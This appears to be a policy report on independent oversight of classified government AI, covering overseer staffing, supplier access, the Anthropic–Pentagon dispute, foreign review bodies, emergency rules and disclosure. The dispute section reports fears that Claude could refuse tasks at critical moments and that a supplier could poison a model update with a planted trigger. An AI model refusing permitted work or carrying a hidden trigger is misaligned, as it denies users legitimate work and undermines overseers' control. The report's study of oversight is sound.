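The existing overseers have few people who could run these tests. The PCLOB had about eight staff in total in March 2017. It has since employed technologists, but most of its work is still legal and policy analysis. AISI, by contrast, took on 23 researchers in the four months to February 2024, and its technical team had more than 30 people by that May.

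The budgets differ as much as the staff. Congress gave the PCLOB roughly $14 million for 2024 and the Pentagon's inspector general roughly $500 million, while AISI has had about £66 million a year. The inspector general's office is by far the largest of the three, with well over a thousand staff, but it also has to audit weapons contracts, military housing and everything else the department pays for. Most of its staff are auditors and investigators who can establish who signed an approval, but few of its jobs require someone who can retrain a language model.

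An overseer would need roughly eight full-time examiners for an agency that runs 60 AI systems, if each system needs two examinations a year and each examination takes one person three weeks. That is 360 weeks of work a year, and each examiner works about 45. Novel systems would take far longer than three weeks to examine. AISI has published the software it uses to run tests and to follow what an agent did, so those tools are free, but the overseer would have to pay for computing time. AISI has found that models show greater abilities when testers let them use more computing time, so an examiner with a small computing budget may underestimate what a system can do.

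Clearances also cause delays. According to Lin, the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance. Clearing an individual is a separate process and can be quicker, but an overseer that starts applying only after a crisis will have nobody to send. Overseers should keep a reserve of cleared specialists, including some who work elsewhere and can join an inquiry at short notice.

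Recruitment is harder because most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress could allow higher pay for a small number of posts. Secondment, or borrowing staff from another employer, is cheaper, and federal law already lets agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profit organisations for up to two years at a time. Someone on loan from an AI company would know more about current models, but should not examine that company's models or those of its competitors. An official on loan from the agency under review has a similar conflict of interest, because that agency will decide their next promotion.

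The agency's own experts are the easiest to rely on because they already have clearances and know the system, but the people who know most about an AI system are often the ones who bought it or need it to work. In the Anthropic case, for example, Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess whether the company posed a risk. Instead, the assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the department's contract with Anthropic at the time. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments because of its expertise, which may be true. An overseer should still question the agency's experts closely and keep enough expertise of its own to repeat their most important tests.

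### What the supplier can see and hand over

The company that trained the model understands it better than any examiner, but may know almost nothing about its use on a classified network. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that, the company cannot read the prompts or the risk scores, change the model, or shut it down. Its limits on military use were promises in a contract, which it had no technical means of enforcing. Other suppliers may have different arrangements, so an overseer should ask about each one.

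A supplier can provide evidence that the agency lacks. A contract could require the supplier to hand over its own test results, a description of the training data, a list of known failures and an account of what changed in each new version. The contract could also require the supplier's engineers to answer an overseer's questions without the agency's permission. Since models often reach the military through another company's software, the main contractor would have to impose the same duties on its subcontractors.

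The contract should also require somebody to keep a working copy of every version of the model. On 5 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems within 180 days. If an overseer learned a year later that one of the removed models had misread intelligence, the logs might survive, but nobody could rerun the model to find out why.

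Suppliers will worry about trade secrets, which is a reason to restrict copying and to hold inspections on secure premises. The Pentagon has the bargaining power to ask them for access. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into all the department's contracts for AI services. The department could add a clause giving overseers access in the same way.

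### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

That clause led to the most public test so far of whether a supplier can restrain the military's use of AI. Anthropic's terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. In negotiations that began in autumn 2025, the company agreed to drop most of its remaining limits but kept two. These barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system can select and attack targets by itself.

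Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses.

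Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from military systems on security grounds. Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws in March, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

The government's first argument is that commanders should decide how the military uses AI because they answer to an elected president, unlike a company. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to the limits, which would be unworkable in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. Thayer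 accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse a task at a critical moment, or that a resentful supplier might tamper with a later version.

Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a department unhappy with the model could simply not buy it. Dunbar said the government normally keeps the supply-risk label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

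### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. In his memorandum justifying the label, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", but two days later he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

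The government's technical argument also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of future updates, and the government then argued that the company might "poison" an update. Lin wrote that many technology suppliers could do that if they wanted to, and that the government had shown no reason to expect it of Anthropic.

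In the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas applied a 2018 law that refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's operation, without mentioning an adversary. The majority concluded that this covers a supplier whose restrictions stop a product from doing what the government needs, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her view that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception.

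The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict, but the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas held that the Pentagon lawfully excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI. He also gave more weight to the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In the majority's view, the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

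The dispute continues. Even before the September ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

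The fear that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model now has little factual support, since the company cannot reach the model and the government stopped relying on the claim. The fear of refusals is better supported, because training builds a model's values into its weights, so Claude could decline an order without anyone at the company doing anything. Katsas wrote that restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Lin describes only one such incident, the CDC's, which involved the commercial version. A poisoned update is also a real possibility, since planting a trigger may not take many documents, but that risk applies to every supplier. An independent examiner could have given the judges better evidence on refusals by giving Claude Gov a few thousand realistic military tasks and counting how many it declined.

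### Why suppliers are a weak check

Anthropic tried harder than most companies would to limit what the military did with its product, and lost most of its classified business within months. A supplier that expects the same treatment has good reason not to voice its doubts.

During one military operation, an Anthropic executive asked another contractor how the Pentagon was using Claude. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Michael's memorandum still cited the episode as a reason to consider the company a security risk. A law that requires suppliers to report concerns to an overseer would therefore have to forbid agencies from excluding them for doing so.

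The Pentagon also has a fair point about legitimacy. Anthropic's two limits may have been wise, but voters did not choose them, and another company could demand limits that are foolish or serve its own interests. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons belong in law, where they would apply to whichever supplier the department uses.

Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, they would have been hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so an analyst could have used Claude to search through Americans' messages without the company finding out. Any future contract with such limits should let an overseer with a security clearance check the logs for breaches.

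## Power to refuse, suspend or correct a system

An overseer that finds a breach in a system's logs still has to get the agency to act on it. Most American overseers can only persuade. Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Germany have overseers whose decisions bind intelligence agencies, and their experience helps show the benefits and drawbacks of such powers.

### From advice to deletion

Suppose a model wrongly flags too many travellers as possible terrorists. The table lists what an overseer could do about it, roughly from the weakest power to the strongest.

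| Power | How an overseer would use it | American bodies that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend a stricter threshold for flagging people | PCLOB, IGs |
| Demand a written reply | Make the agency accept or reject the advice by a fixed date | IGs, for audits |
| Notify the legislature | Tell Congress that the agency has left the fault in place | PCLOB, IGs |
| Require correction | Order a stricter threshold within 30 days | FISC |
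| Suspend | Stop the flagging until the agency fixes the fault | FISC |
| Refuse in advance | Keep the model out of use | FISC |
| Order deletion | Make the agency erase the wrong flags | FISC, in part |

Agencies have six months to accept or reject an inspector general's audit recommendations. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has nearly all the binding powers, but only over surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so it could do nothing about a travel model that ran on airline records. The court's rules require the government to explain how it will dispose of information it collected in violation of an order.

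The ranking is rough because the disruption each power causes depends on when the oversight body uses it. Refusing a model that nobody uses yet disrupts an agency little, while suspending one that border officers rely on could cause long queues or missed threats.

### Britain's judicial commissioners

When a British intelligence agency wants to intercept someone's messages or hack a device, a minister must sign a warrant and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. The commissioner reviews the minister's reasons for finding the warrant necessary and proportionate. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has 13 commissioners, who each work 80 days a year, as well as inspectors and other staff. Its budget for 2025–26 is £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before.

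IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists 13 refusals that year, eight of them of requests to hack devices. The commissioners considered roughly 7,200 requests that they could have refused, so they turned down about 0.2%. They also asked for clarification in 93 cases, most of which ended in approval after the agency explained or revised its request. As with the FISC, the refusal rate is a poor guide to how strict the commissioners are. If a commissioner refuses a warrant, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide instead.

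The commissioners can consult a Technology Advisory Panel of experts from universities, government and industry. The panel cannot block a warrant, but its members join inspections, including those of MI5 and GCHQ in 2024. It also helped IPCO define which uses of AI its inspectors should examine. The definition covers tools that help staff apply for surveillance powers, analyse the data, or decide what to share and delete. It also covers AI features in ordinary software, which an agency might otherwise fail to list because it didn't buy them as AI. The panel has since published a framework for judging whether a model is proportionate, which IPCO (2025) describes as a practical tool and not a substitute for the legal test.

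A 2024 law created lighter rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. In draft guidance, the government suggested that using a dataset to build and test machine-learning models could help it qualify. IPCO agreed that this use was relevant, but warned that it could count against the dataset, depending on what the model was for. For example, people who post holiday photographs may not mind strangers seeing them, but may object if an agency uses them to train a face-recognition model.

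### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who works part-time, reviews ministers' authorisations for two agencies to do things that might break the law or intrude on Canadians' privacy. The agencies are the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026) explains that these authorisations generally last up to 12 months and take effect only if the commissioner approves them.

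Each authorisation covers a broad set of activities, so there are few of them. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) lists 14 decisions, the most in any year since the post began in 2019. The commissioner, Simon Noël, approved 13 authorisations in full and one in part. In the partly approved one, CSIS wanted permission for nine classes of otherwise illegal acts by its staff and sources. Noël approved the eight familiar classes but rejected the new one because the minister had not explained how the acts would stay within legal limits, or considered their effect on universities, the press and democratic institutions.

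Noël can also approve a request for a shorter period than the agency wants. In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a dataset about foreigners for five years. He allowed one year, because CSIS had not given him information about an incident in which it kept Canadians' data for too long. CSIS provided the information, and he approved the renewal in 2025. In another renewal, he pointed out that CSIS had rarely searched the dataset in five years, which made its claim to need the data look weaker. An approver of AI systems could similarly allow a model for three months while the agency completes its tests, and later ask whether anyone uses it.

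The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner did these reviews in 2024–25 with the equivalent of only 4.5 full-time staff and C$1.6 million, and met every legal deadline. The government can challenge a decision in the Federal Court. The commissioner's main limitation is that he has no right to see confidential Cabinet documents, even when the minister relied on them.

A separate body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), investigates the agencies' past actions and makes non-binding recommendations. CFJC Today reports that NSIRA found CSIS might be breaking the law in how it reported possibly unlawful activities, and called its concerns "longstanding". In 2025 CSIS adopted a broader reading of its duty to report. Persuasion seems to have helped eventually, but a binding order could have brought about the change much sooner.

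### The Dutch approval board and review committee

The Netherlands makes thousands of binding decisions a year on requests from its civilian (AIVD) and military (MIVD) intelligence services. A minister must approve a request before it goes to the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), a board of two experienced judges or former judges and one technical expert. Permission usually lasts three months, after which the service must apply again.

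The TIB ruled on 4,615 requests in 2025 and found 206 unlawful, or 4.5%, up from 3.6% the year before. In nearly 70% of those cases, the service later submitted a revised request that passed, sometimes with a narrower plan. Only 60 requests, 1.3% of the total, remained blocked. Reporting these outcomes is more useful than giving a single refusal rate because it separates requests that could be fixed from lasting disagreements. More than a quarter of the AIVD's rejected requests failed for avoidable reasons such as missing information, which the TIB partly blames on weaker legal checks inside the service. Other rejections raised matters of principle, such as spying on people who pose no threat in order to learn about someone who does.

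In one hacking case, the MIVD left known technical risks out of its request, but the TIB already knew about them. The board ruled that the minister could not have judged whether the operation was proportionate without that information. A board made up only of lawyers might not have noticed the omission. The TIB had 17 people at the end of 2025 and a budget of €2.15 million, or about €470 for each request.

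A second body, the review committee CTIVD, checks what the services do during and after an operation. According to CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025*, its staff can look directly in the services' computer systems, and it can question employees under oath. In most areas, though, it can only report what it finds. In December 2023 it told the services that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no proper legal basis. It told ministers in April 2024 and parliament in February 2025. Ministers disagreed, and two years after the first warning the services were still drafting rules for the partnerships.

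In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an exploratory inquiry into AI and automated data analysis at both services. It planned to map the main uses and their risks to citizens, then decide whether to investigate the lawfulness of any of those uses.

### Germany's Independent Control Council

In 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, needed independent, court-like control over its surveillance of foreigners abroad. The Independent Control Council began this work in 2022. The BND's most intrusive surveillance measures need advance approval from the council's six judicial members, who come from the country's highest courts. A second branch of the council inspects the service and can take an unresolved objection to the judges for a final decision. The council reports to parliament's intelligence oversight panel, which normally meets in secret,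 so outsiders have much less evidence for judging the council than for judging the Dutch board.

The new council has also complicated the position of an older overseer, the federal data protection commissioner. When the BND refused the commissioner access to information, the commissioner complained to the chancellor's office, which replied that the council had the leading role. The commissioner then sued. heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information* reports that the court rejected the lawsuit without deciding how powers were divided between the two bodies. If two bodies oversee the same AI system, the law should say who settles disputes over access, because an agency could otherwise use one overseer's role as an excuse to refuse access to the other.

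### Whether binding review slows operations

Agencies object that they cannot wait for permission when an opponent moves quickly. A hacker may switch to a new server overnight, and the old Dutch rules could require an agency to submit a new request before following. In a letter to parliament, the TIB (2025) recalled that the services had found the 2017 intelligence law obstructive.

A temporary law took effect in July 2024 for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, mainly Russia and China. It removed the need for prior approval for some steps, such as exploring a computer system before hacking it, or adding a target's new phone or server to an existing operation. In return, it allowed the CTIVD to order a service to stop using a power or to delete data. The law also let ministers appeal against either overseer's decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest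 administrative court.

The two responsible ministers, Rijkaart and Brekelmans (2025), wrote in *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet*, their evaluation of the law for parliament, that adding servers and phones without a new request had made the services more effective. They also complained that the TIB had taken more than four weeks over a few requests, and suggested a legal deadline. But by its own figures, the TIB dealt with about 96% of requests in 2025 within a week of the minister's approval. It also reported no delays in 2024, despite a record workload (TIB, 2025). A week is acceptable for a planned operation but too slow against a hacker who moves overnight, so these figures do not answer the strongest part of the objection.

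The faster system was slow to start. The CTIVD lacked staff and secure office space, and could not fully supervise the new powers until October 2025, 15 months after the law took effect. The government had promised it ten extra posts in 2022. The TIB would not assess requests for operations that the CTIVD could not supervise, so the services could not use some of their new powers. They still cannot use the new law to run automated analysis on bulk-intercepted data about who contacts whom, because they and the overseers disagree about the scope of a related rule. In 2025 only 70 requests, or 1.5%, used the temporary law, and the ministers accept that it is too early to judge.

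The possibility of appeal has also slowed the process, because the TIB now writes longer decisions in case a court examines every part of them. But the only appeal so far corrected a mistake. In May 2025 the Council of State found that the TIB had misunderstood the scope of an operation and how the service would reduce the data it collected, and told the TIB to decide again.

By December 2025, the CTIVD had not used its power to stop an operation or delete data. In a letter published with the ministers' evaluation, it argued that the possibility of a binding order had made its milder interventions more effective. This is plausible, but the services may take the threat less seriously if the committee never carries it out.

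Overseers and commentators elsewhere also reject the claim that review hinders intelligence work. The German data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, told heise online in *BfDI* that she thought supervision could not impair the BND's work. Wark writes in *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key* that Canada's commissioner is "not in the business of gumming up stuff". Canada's experience only partly answers the claim, because reviewing 14 broad authorisations a year is very different from ruling on nearly 100 requests a week.

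An AI overseer could follow the Dutch compromise by approving a system's purpose and limits in advance, then letting the agency make small changes within them. The agency could add a new server to a model that monitors one group of hackers, and tell the overseer the same day. Using the model on a different group would need new approval. The overseer must have its staff and access in place before the agency gets this freedom.

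### Emergencies and time limits

All four of the systems below let the government act first and face review later in an emergency.

| System | Who can allow emergency use | What happens next | If the overseer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, FISA | The attorney general | The government must apply to the FISC within seven days | Surveillance stops, and the government generally cannot use what it learned about Americans |
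| Britain | The official who issues the warrant | A commissioner decides within three working days | The warrant ends, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected |
| Canada, CSE | The defence minister | Permission expires after at most five days; the minister must notify the commissioner and NSIRA | The commissioner has no vote on emergency permission |
| Netherlands | The minister, orally | The service must send a written request without delay | The service must destroy what it collected |

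An emergency rule for AI could combine features of these. Suppose a military command has approval to use a translation model for Arabic and wants to use it for Somali during a hostage crisis. The commander allows it and tells the overseer that day. The permission ends after three days unless the overseer extends it. If the overseer refuses, the command stops using the model for Somali and withdraws the translations. A month later, inspectors check whether the emergency was real, and linguists compare a sample of the translations with the originals.

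Such exceptions can become routine. In Britain in 2024, 19% of warrants for hacking particular devices (565 of 3,028) were urgent, as were 9% of warrants for intercepting particular people's communications. Many may have been justified, since police use these powers in kidnappings and similar cases. But IPCO also handled a growing number of requests for phone and internet records that authorities had placed in a category meant only for urgent operational needs. In the Netherlands, the share of requests that were urgent is much lower, and fell from 5.7% in 2023 to 2.9% in 2025.

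One safeguard is a strict definition of an emergency. Under the Dutch rule, a situation is an emergency only if the service must act within seven days of learning about it, so the service cannot create an emergency by waiting. The penalties for misuse are weaker. The TIB found that the services had used the emergency procedure improperly 14 times in 2024 and four times in 2025, but it only recorded the 2025 breaches. An AI overseer could require senior officials to approve any further emergency use by the same office.

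Renewals need a limit too, because an agency that can renew a 30-day permission 11 times has almost a full year without proper review. One extension should be enough. A "pilot" that uses live data should also count as use, or an agency could keep a system in testing for years. The Dutch temporary law shows how exploration can grow. Under it, the services no longer have to justify each channel when they sample internet cables to see what might be useful, and in 2025 they sampled more data streams, of more kinds.

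The share of systems running on emergency permission can also be misleading, so an overseer should also count the share of alerts those systems produce. An agency might run only two of its 50 systems, or 4%, on emergency permission. If those two produce 600,000 of the agency's million alerts a year, 60% of its alerts come from systems that nobody outside the agency has reviewed.

Time-limited approval lets an overseer use evidence that did not exist when the approval was first given. The TIB reviews requests to renew Dutch cable interception, and finds that the services collect a great deal of data for little relevant intelligence. It now considers this when judging whether a renewal is proportionate. Renewal reviews for AI could similarly compare a model's promised benefits with its results.

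### Suspending a system already in use

An overseer may find it hard to stop a long-running system that an agency depends on. In 2025 the TIB expected to find the renewal of a years-old operation unlawful under the temporary law. It worried that stopping the operation during an appeal would harm national security, so it suggested that the service also apply under the older law. The service did, and the TIB immediately approved that request while rejecting the other, which may have been a sensible outcome.

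The same pressure would arise with the language model that summarises intercepted messages. Suppose each analyst gets 400 summaries a shift but could read only 80 original messages in that time. Switching the model off would leave 320 messages per analyst unread. The overseer might do less harm by suspending the model for the one language in which it makes serious errors, restoring the previous approved version, or requiring analysts to read the original before acting on a summary. The order should be stricter for a faulty model that picks targets. The military should stop using it for strikes at once, but could keep testing it on old footage.

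The approval should therefore include a plan for working without the system. The agency could keep the last approved version ready and practise switching the current one off for a day, twice a year. These drills would show how a suspension affects the agency's work before anyone needs to order one. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products may be reasonable for changing suppliers, but an agency needs to be able to switch off a dangerously faulty system within hours.

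Stopping the model does not undo what it has already done. Its false matches may be on watchlists or in reports that other agencies have copied, so the agency needs a record of where each output went. Removing the effect of training data is harder, because a trained model keeps much of what it learned after the files are deleted. The agency may have to return to a version from before that training. In a 2021 commercial case, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete models it had built from users' pictures as well as pictures it had wrongly kept.

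An overseer also needs to verify that the agency has obeyed, without relying on the agency's own account. In a recent British case, MI5 gave false evidence to the High Court and a tribunal about an agent known as Agent X, and the prime minister directed the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to investigate how it happened. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the secret version of the report went to the prime minister and the courts in July 2026. Overseers can also have trouble getting documents. In 2023 the foreign secretary denied the commissioner access to certain papers, the first such refusal by any authority, and the government released them only in September 2024.

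To check a suspension, inspectors should first confirm that the agency has disabled every account and program that could send work to the model. They can then look for continuing activity in the server records and put a harmless test message into the normal flow of intercepts. If a summary of that message reaches an analyst, something is still running. The CTIVD already does similar checks in another area. At least twice a year, it goes directly into the services' systems to sample their records on newly discovered software flaws.

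Inspectors should also visit the contractors that hold copies of the model, but IPCO warns that auditing an agency's access to data held by another company can be technically impossible or expose an operation. An AI contract should therefore require secure, complete logs before the system goes into use. A suspension order has to name the task as well as the model, or the agency could give the same work to a different model.

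## What the public is told, and what it can verify

Inspectors can report in secret that an agency has switched off a faulty system. The public learns of this only if an official with the power to declassify the report does so. In the United States, that power belongs to the executive branch, which also runs the systems.

### How a secret ruling becomes public

In 2015, Congress created a separate legal procedure for releasing FISC rulings that contain a significant interpretation of the law. Under the current text, which PolicyRisk reprints, a ruling goes through these steps.

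1. A judge signs a classified ruling, and the Justice Department passes it to committees in Congress.
2. The director of national intelligence, consulting the attorney general, starts a declassification review.
3. Officials mark the passages they want to keep secret.
4. The director must finish the review as soon as practicable, and at most 180 days after it began.
5. The director publishes the ruling, usually with parts blacked out. If national security requires it, the director can withhold the whole ruling, but the attorney general must then write an unclassified summary of the legal interpretation.

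The judge writes the ruling but does not control when the public can read it. The American Civil Liberties Union tried to change this by arguing that the public has a right to read the court's opinions, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021. Theodore Olson, a former solicitor general, objected to leaving publication to the executive branch alone (Washington Times, 2021).

The agencies need a part in the review because a judge may not realise that a date and a city together identify an informer, while the officer who recruited the informer will see it at once. But the same review lets officials delay a ruling that embarrasses them, and the law sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

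### The ruling of 17 March 2026

The FISC renewed Section 702 for a year on 17 March 2026, and the government has yet to publish the ruling. *Senators* (2026), an article summarising WIRED's reporting, gives the fullest account of the ruling's contents.

*Senators* (2026) reports that the court objected to filter tools that let analysts find Americans' messages in the collected data without the approvals, written reasons and record-keeping that the law requires. The advocacy group Demand Progress added that the agencies had kept no audit trail of these searches, so it may never be known how they used the tools.

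| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March | The court renews the programme |
| About 30 April | The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee ask for the ruling's release within 15 days |
| Mid-May | The 15 days pass without a release |
| 12 June | Section 702 lapses, but surveillance continues under the ruling |
| 13 September | 180 days have passed since the ruling |
| 7 October | EPIC requests the ruling under FOIA |
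| 15 October | ODNI agrees to handle the request quickly |
| 6 November | The date by which Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wanted the delay explained |
| 24 November | EPIC sues ODNI |

ODNI granted fast-track treatment but then did not answer two requests for an update, according to EPIC's complaint, as reported in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). The ruling was still secret when Rijo wrote on 28 November.

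The government's one possible defence on the date is that its 180 days run from the start of the review, not from the ruling, and the law does not say when the review must start. But *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office, quotes the committee leaders' letter, which described the review as already under way. The Washington Times (2026) dates the promise of that letter to 30 April. Even if the review began only that day, the 180 days ended in late October, four weeks before EPIC sued. A better law would count the days from the ruling, so that nobody could gain time by starting the review late.

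The previous year's ruling shows that the government can meet the deadline. The court issued it on 18 March 2025, and ODNI (2025) published it with redactions 178 days later, on 12 September. The 2026 ruling may be harder to redact, particularly if it describes how the filters work. But officials had already sent members of Congress unclassified talking points about it, which The American Prospect says the New York Times obtained. If officials could safely describe part of the ruling when they were seeking votes, they could probably have published at least that part of it.

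The timing helped the administration, whatever its motive. According to Demand Progress, most members of Congress had no access to the ruling while they debated whether to renew the programme. EPIC calls the ruling the only legal document allowing the surveillance to continue. The Cato Institute (2026) describes a similar delay that spring, when it sued for records of Section 702 violations. The FBI had finished reviewing the records by 23 March but held them for more than two weeks after that, as a vote on renewal approached.

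Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of misusing Section 702 and breaking the law to hide it. The evidence for a missed deadline is strong, but without the court's ruling, outsiders cannot judge how serious the misuse was or whether analysts broke the rules deliberately.

The 180-day rule may not help EPIC much in court. In an earlier case, a federal judge in California held that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could not rely on the declassification law in a FOIA suit. The group describes the decision in *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions*. That decision does not bind the Washington judge hearing EPIC's case, and FOIA lets a judge read the ruling privately and order the release of any part that is not properly classified.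 Even if EPIC wins, the win could come after Congress has voted.

### A number that was secret until June 2025

When the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts first published its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* for 2024, it blacked out the number of Section 702 certifications submitted and the number still pending. It restored both in June 2025 because, according to a note in the report, the executive branch no longer considered them classified.

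The note doesn't explain the original secrecy. Perhaps the court was still considering the certification on drug trafficking at the end of 2024, and an extra pending case might have hinted at a new subject of surveillance. That would be a weak reason, because Congress had publicly added the subject to the law that April.

The corrected report also includes the number of times the two surveillance courts used their contempt powers. The first version had left out this figure, which Congress had required since 2024.

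Officials who see a figure before deciding whether to publish it may be influenced by how it looks. An oversight body for AI should therefore agree with the agencies, before the year begins, which figures it will publish. An agency that later wanted to hide one would have to explain what had changed.

### What the existing disclosures reveal

The government already publishes a good deal about secret surveillance, though much less about classified AI.

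| Disclosure | What a reader can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Court statistics | How often judges changed or refused requests | What the changes were, and which activities never reached the court |
| ODNI's yearly statistics | How many people the government targeted and how often agencies searched for Americans | Often, why a number rose or fell |
| Redacted rulings | How a judge read the law, and some violations | The technique, and sometimes the scale |
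| Unclassified summaries | The main legal conclusion | Whether the summary is fair |
| Classified reports to Congress | Usually only that the reports exist | Their findings, unless the government releases them |
| AI use inventories | Civilian agencies' AI systems | National security systems |

For AI, the gap in the inventories matters most, because without a total count of systems, outsiders can't tell whether an overseer has examined most of them or hardly any.

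Even exact totals can mislead readers who do not know what caused them. The NSA usually hides Americans' names in its reports, but other agencies can ask to see them. ODNI counted 24,487 identities revealed this way in 2025, almost twice the 12,873 of the year before. It attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, a reader might have concluded that officials had become much more interested in Americans.

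Another figure, the number of FBI searches for Americans made for "discovery" (the process in which the two sides in a court case exchange evidence), rose from 113 to 1,081. ODNI says the number depends on how many cases there are and of what kind. That is plausible, but readers can't check it. ODNI also warns that it often cannot explain a change without revealing secrets, and that it sometimes has to revise past figures. An overseer with access to the files could confirm that an explanation is true, even if it cannot publish the evidence.

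### A yearly public account for classified AI

An AI overseer could publish a short table like the one below every year. The numbers are invented.

| Figure | Total | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 60 | 48 with a current approval, 12 without |
| Systems the overseer tested itself | 30 | Chosen at random |
| New uses that agencies proposed | 40 | 18 approved as proposed, 12 approved after changes, 6 withdrawn, 4 refused |
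| Serious incidents | 9 | 5 reported by agencies, 4 found by inspectors |
| Recommendations more than six months old | 25 | 16 carried out, 2 rejected with reasons, 7 unresolved |
| Requests for access that agencies refused | 1 | Still in dispute |

A reader who knows nothing about the systems can learn from these figures that a fifth of them are running without a current approval. Inspectors tested only half the systems and found four incidents that the agencies had not reported. If the other half are similar, they probably had about four more unreported incidents.

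The definitions need to stay the same from year to year. If an agency could relabel a "serious incident" as a "performance issue", the count would fall even if the systems had not improved. The overseer should set the definitions and, whenever it changes them, recalculate the old figures under the new ones and republish them.

### Deadlines that work without the agency's help

American law already sets some release dates that require no new decision. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on releasing records, sends agencies recommendations on their declassification programmes. The recommendations become public after 60 days, according to the statute published by GovInfo. Permanently valuable records generally lose their classification automatically after 25 years, under rules reproduced by eCFR, although agencies can claim exemptions.

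An AI overseer could use a much shorter timetable.

1. The overseer writes a public version alongside each secret finding, leaving out operational details.
2. The agency has 45 days to object to particular words and explain what damage each would cause.
3. On day 46, the overseer publishes everything to which the agency has not objected.
4. An independent arbiter rules on the remaining passages within 30 days.

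Automatically releasing the secret version would be reckless, because an overworked official who missed a deadline could expose an informer. Releasing a version the overseer wrote for the public carries much less risk.

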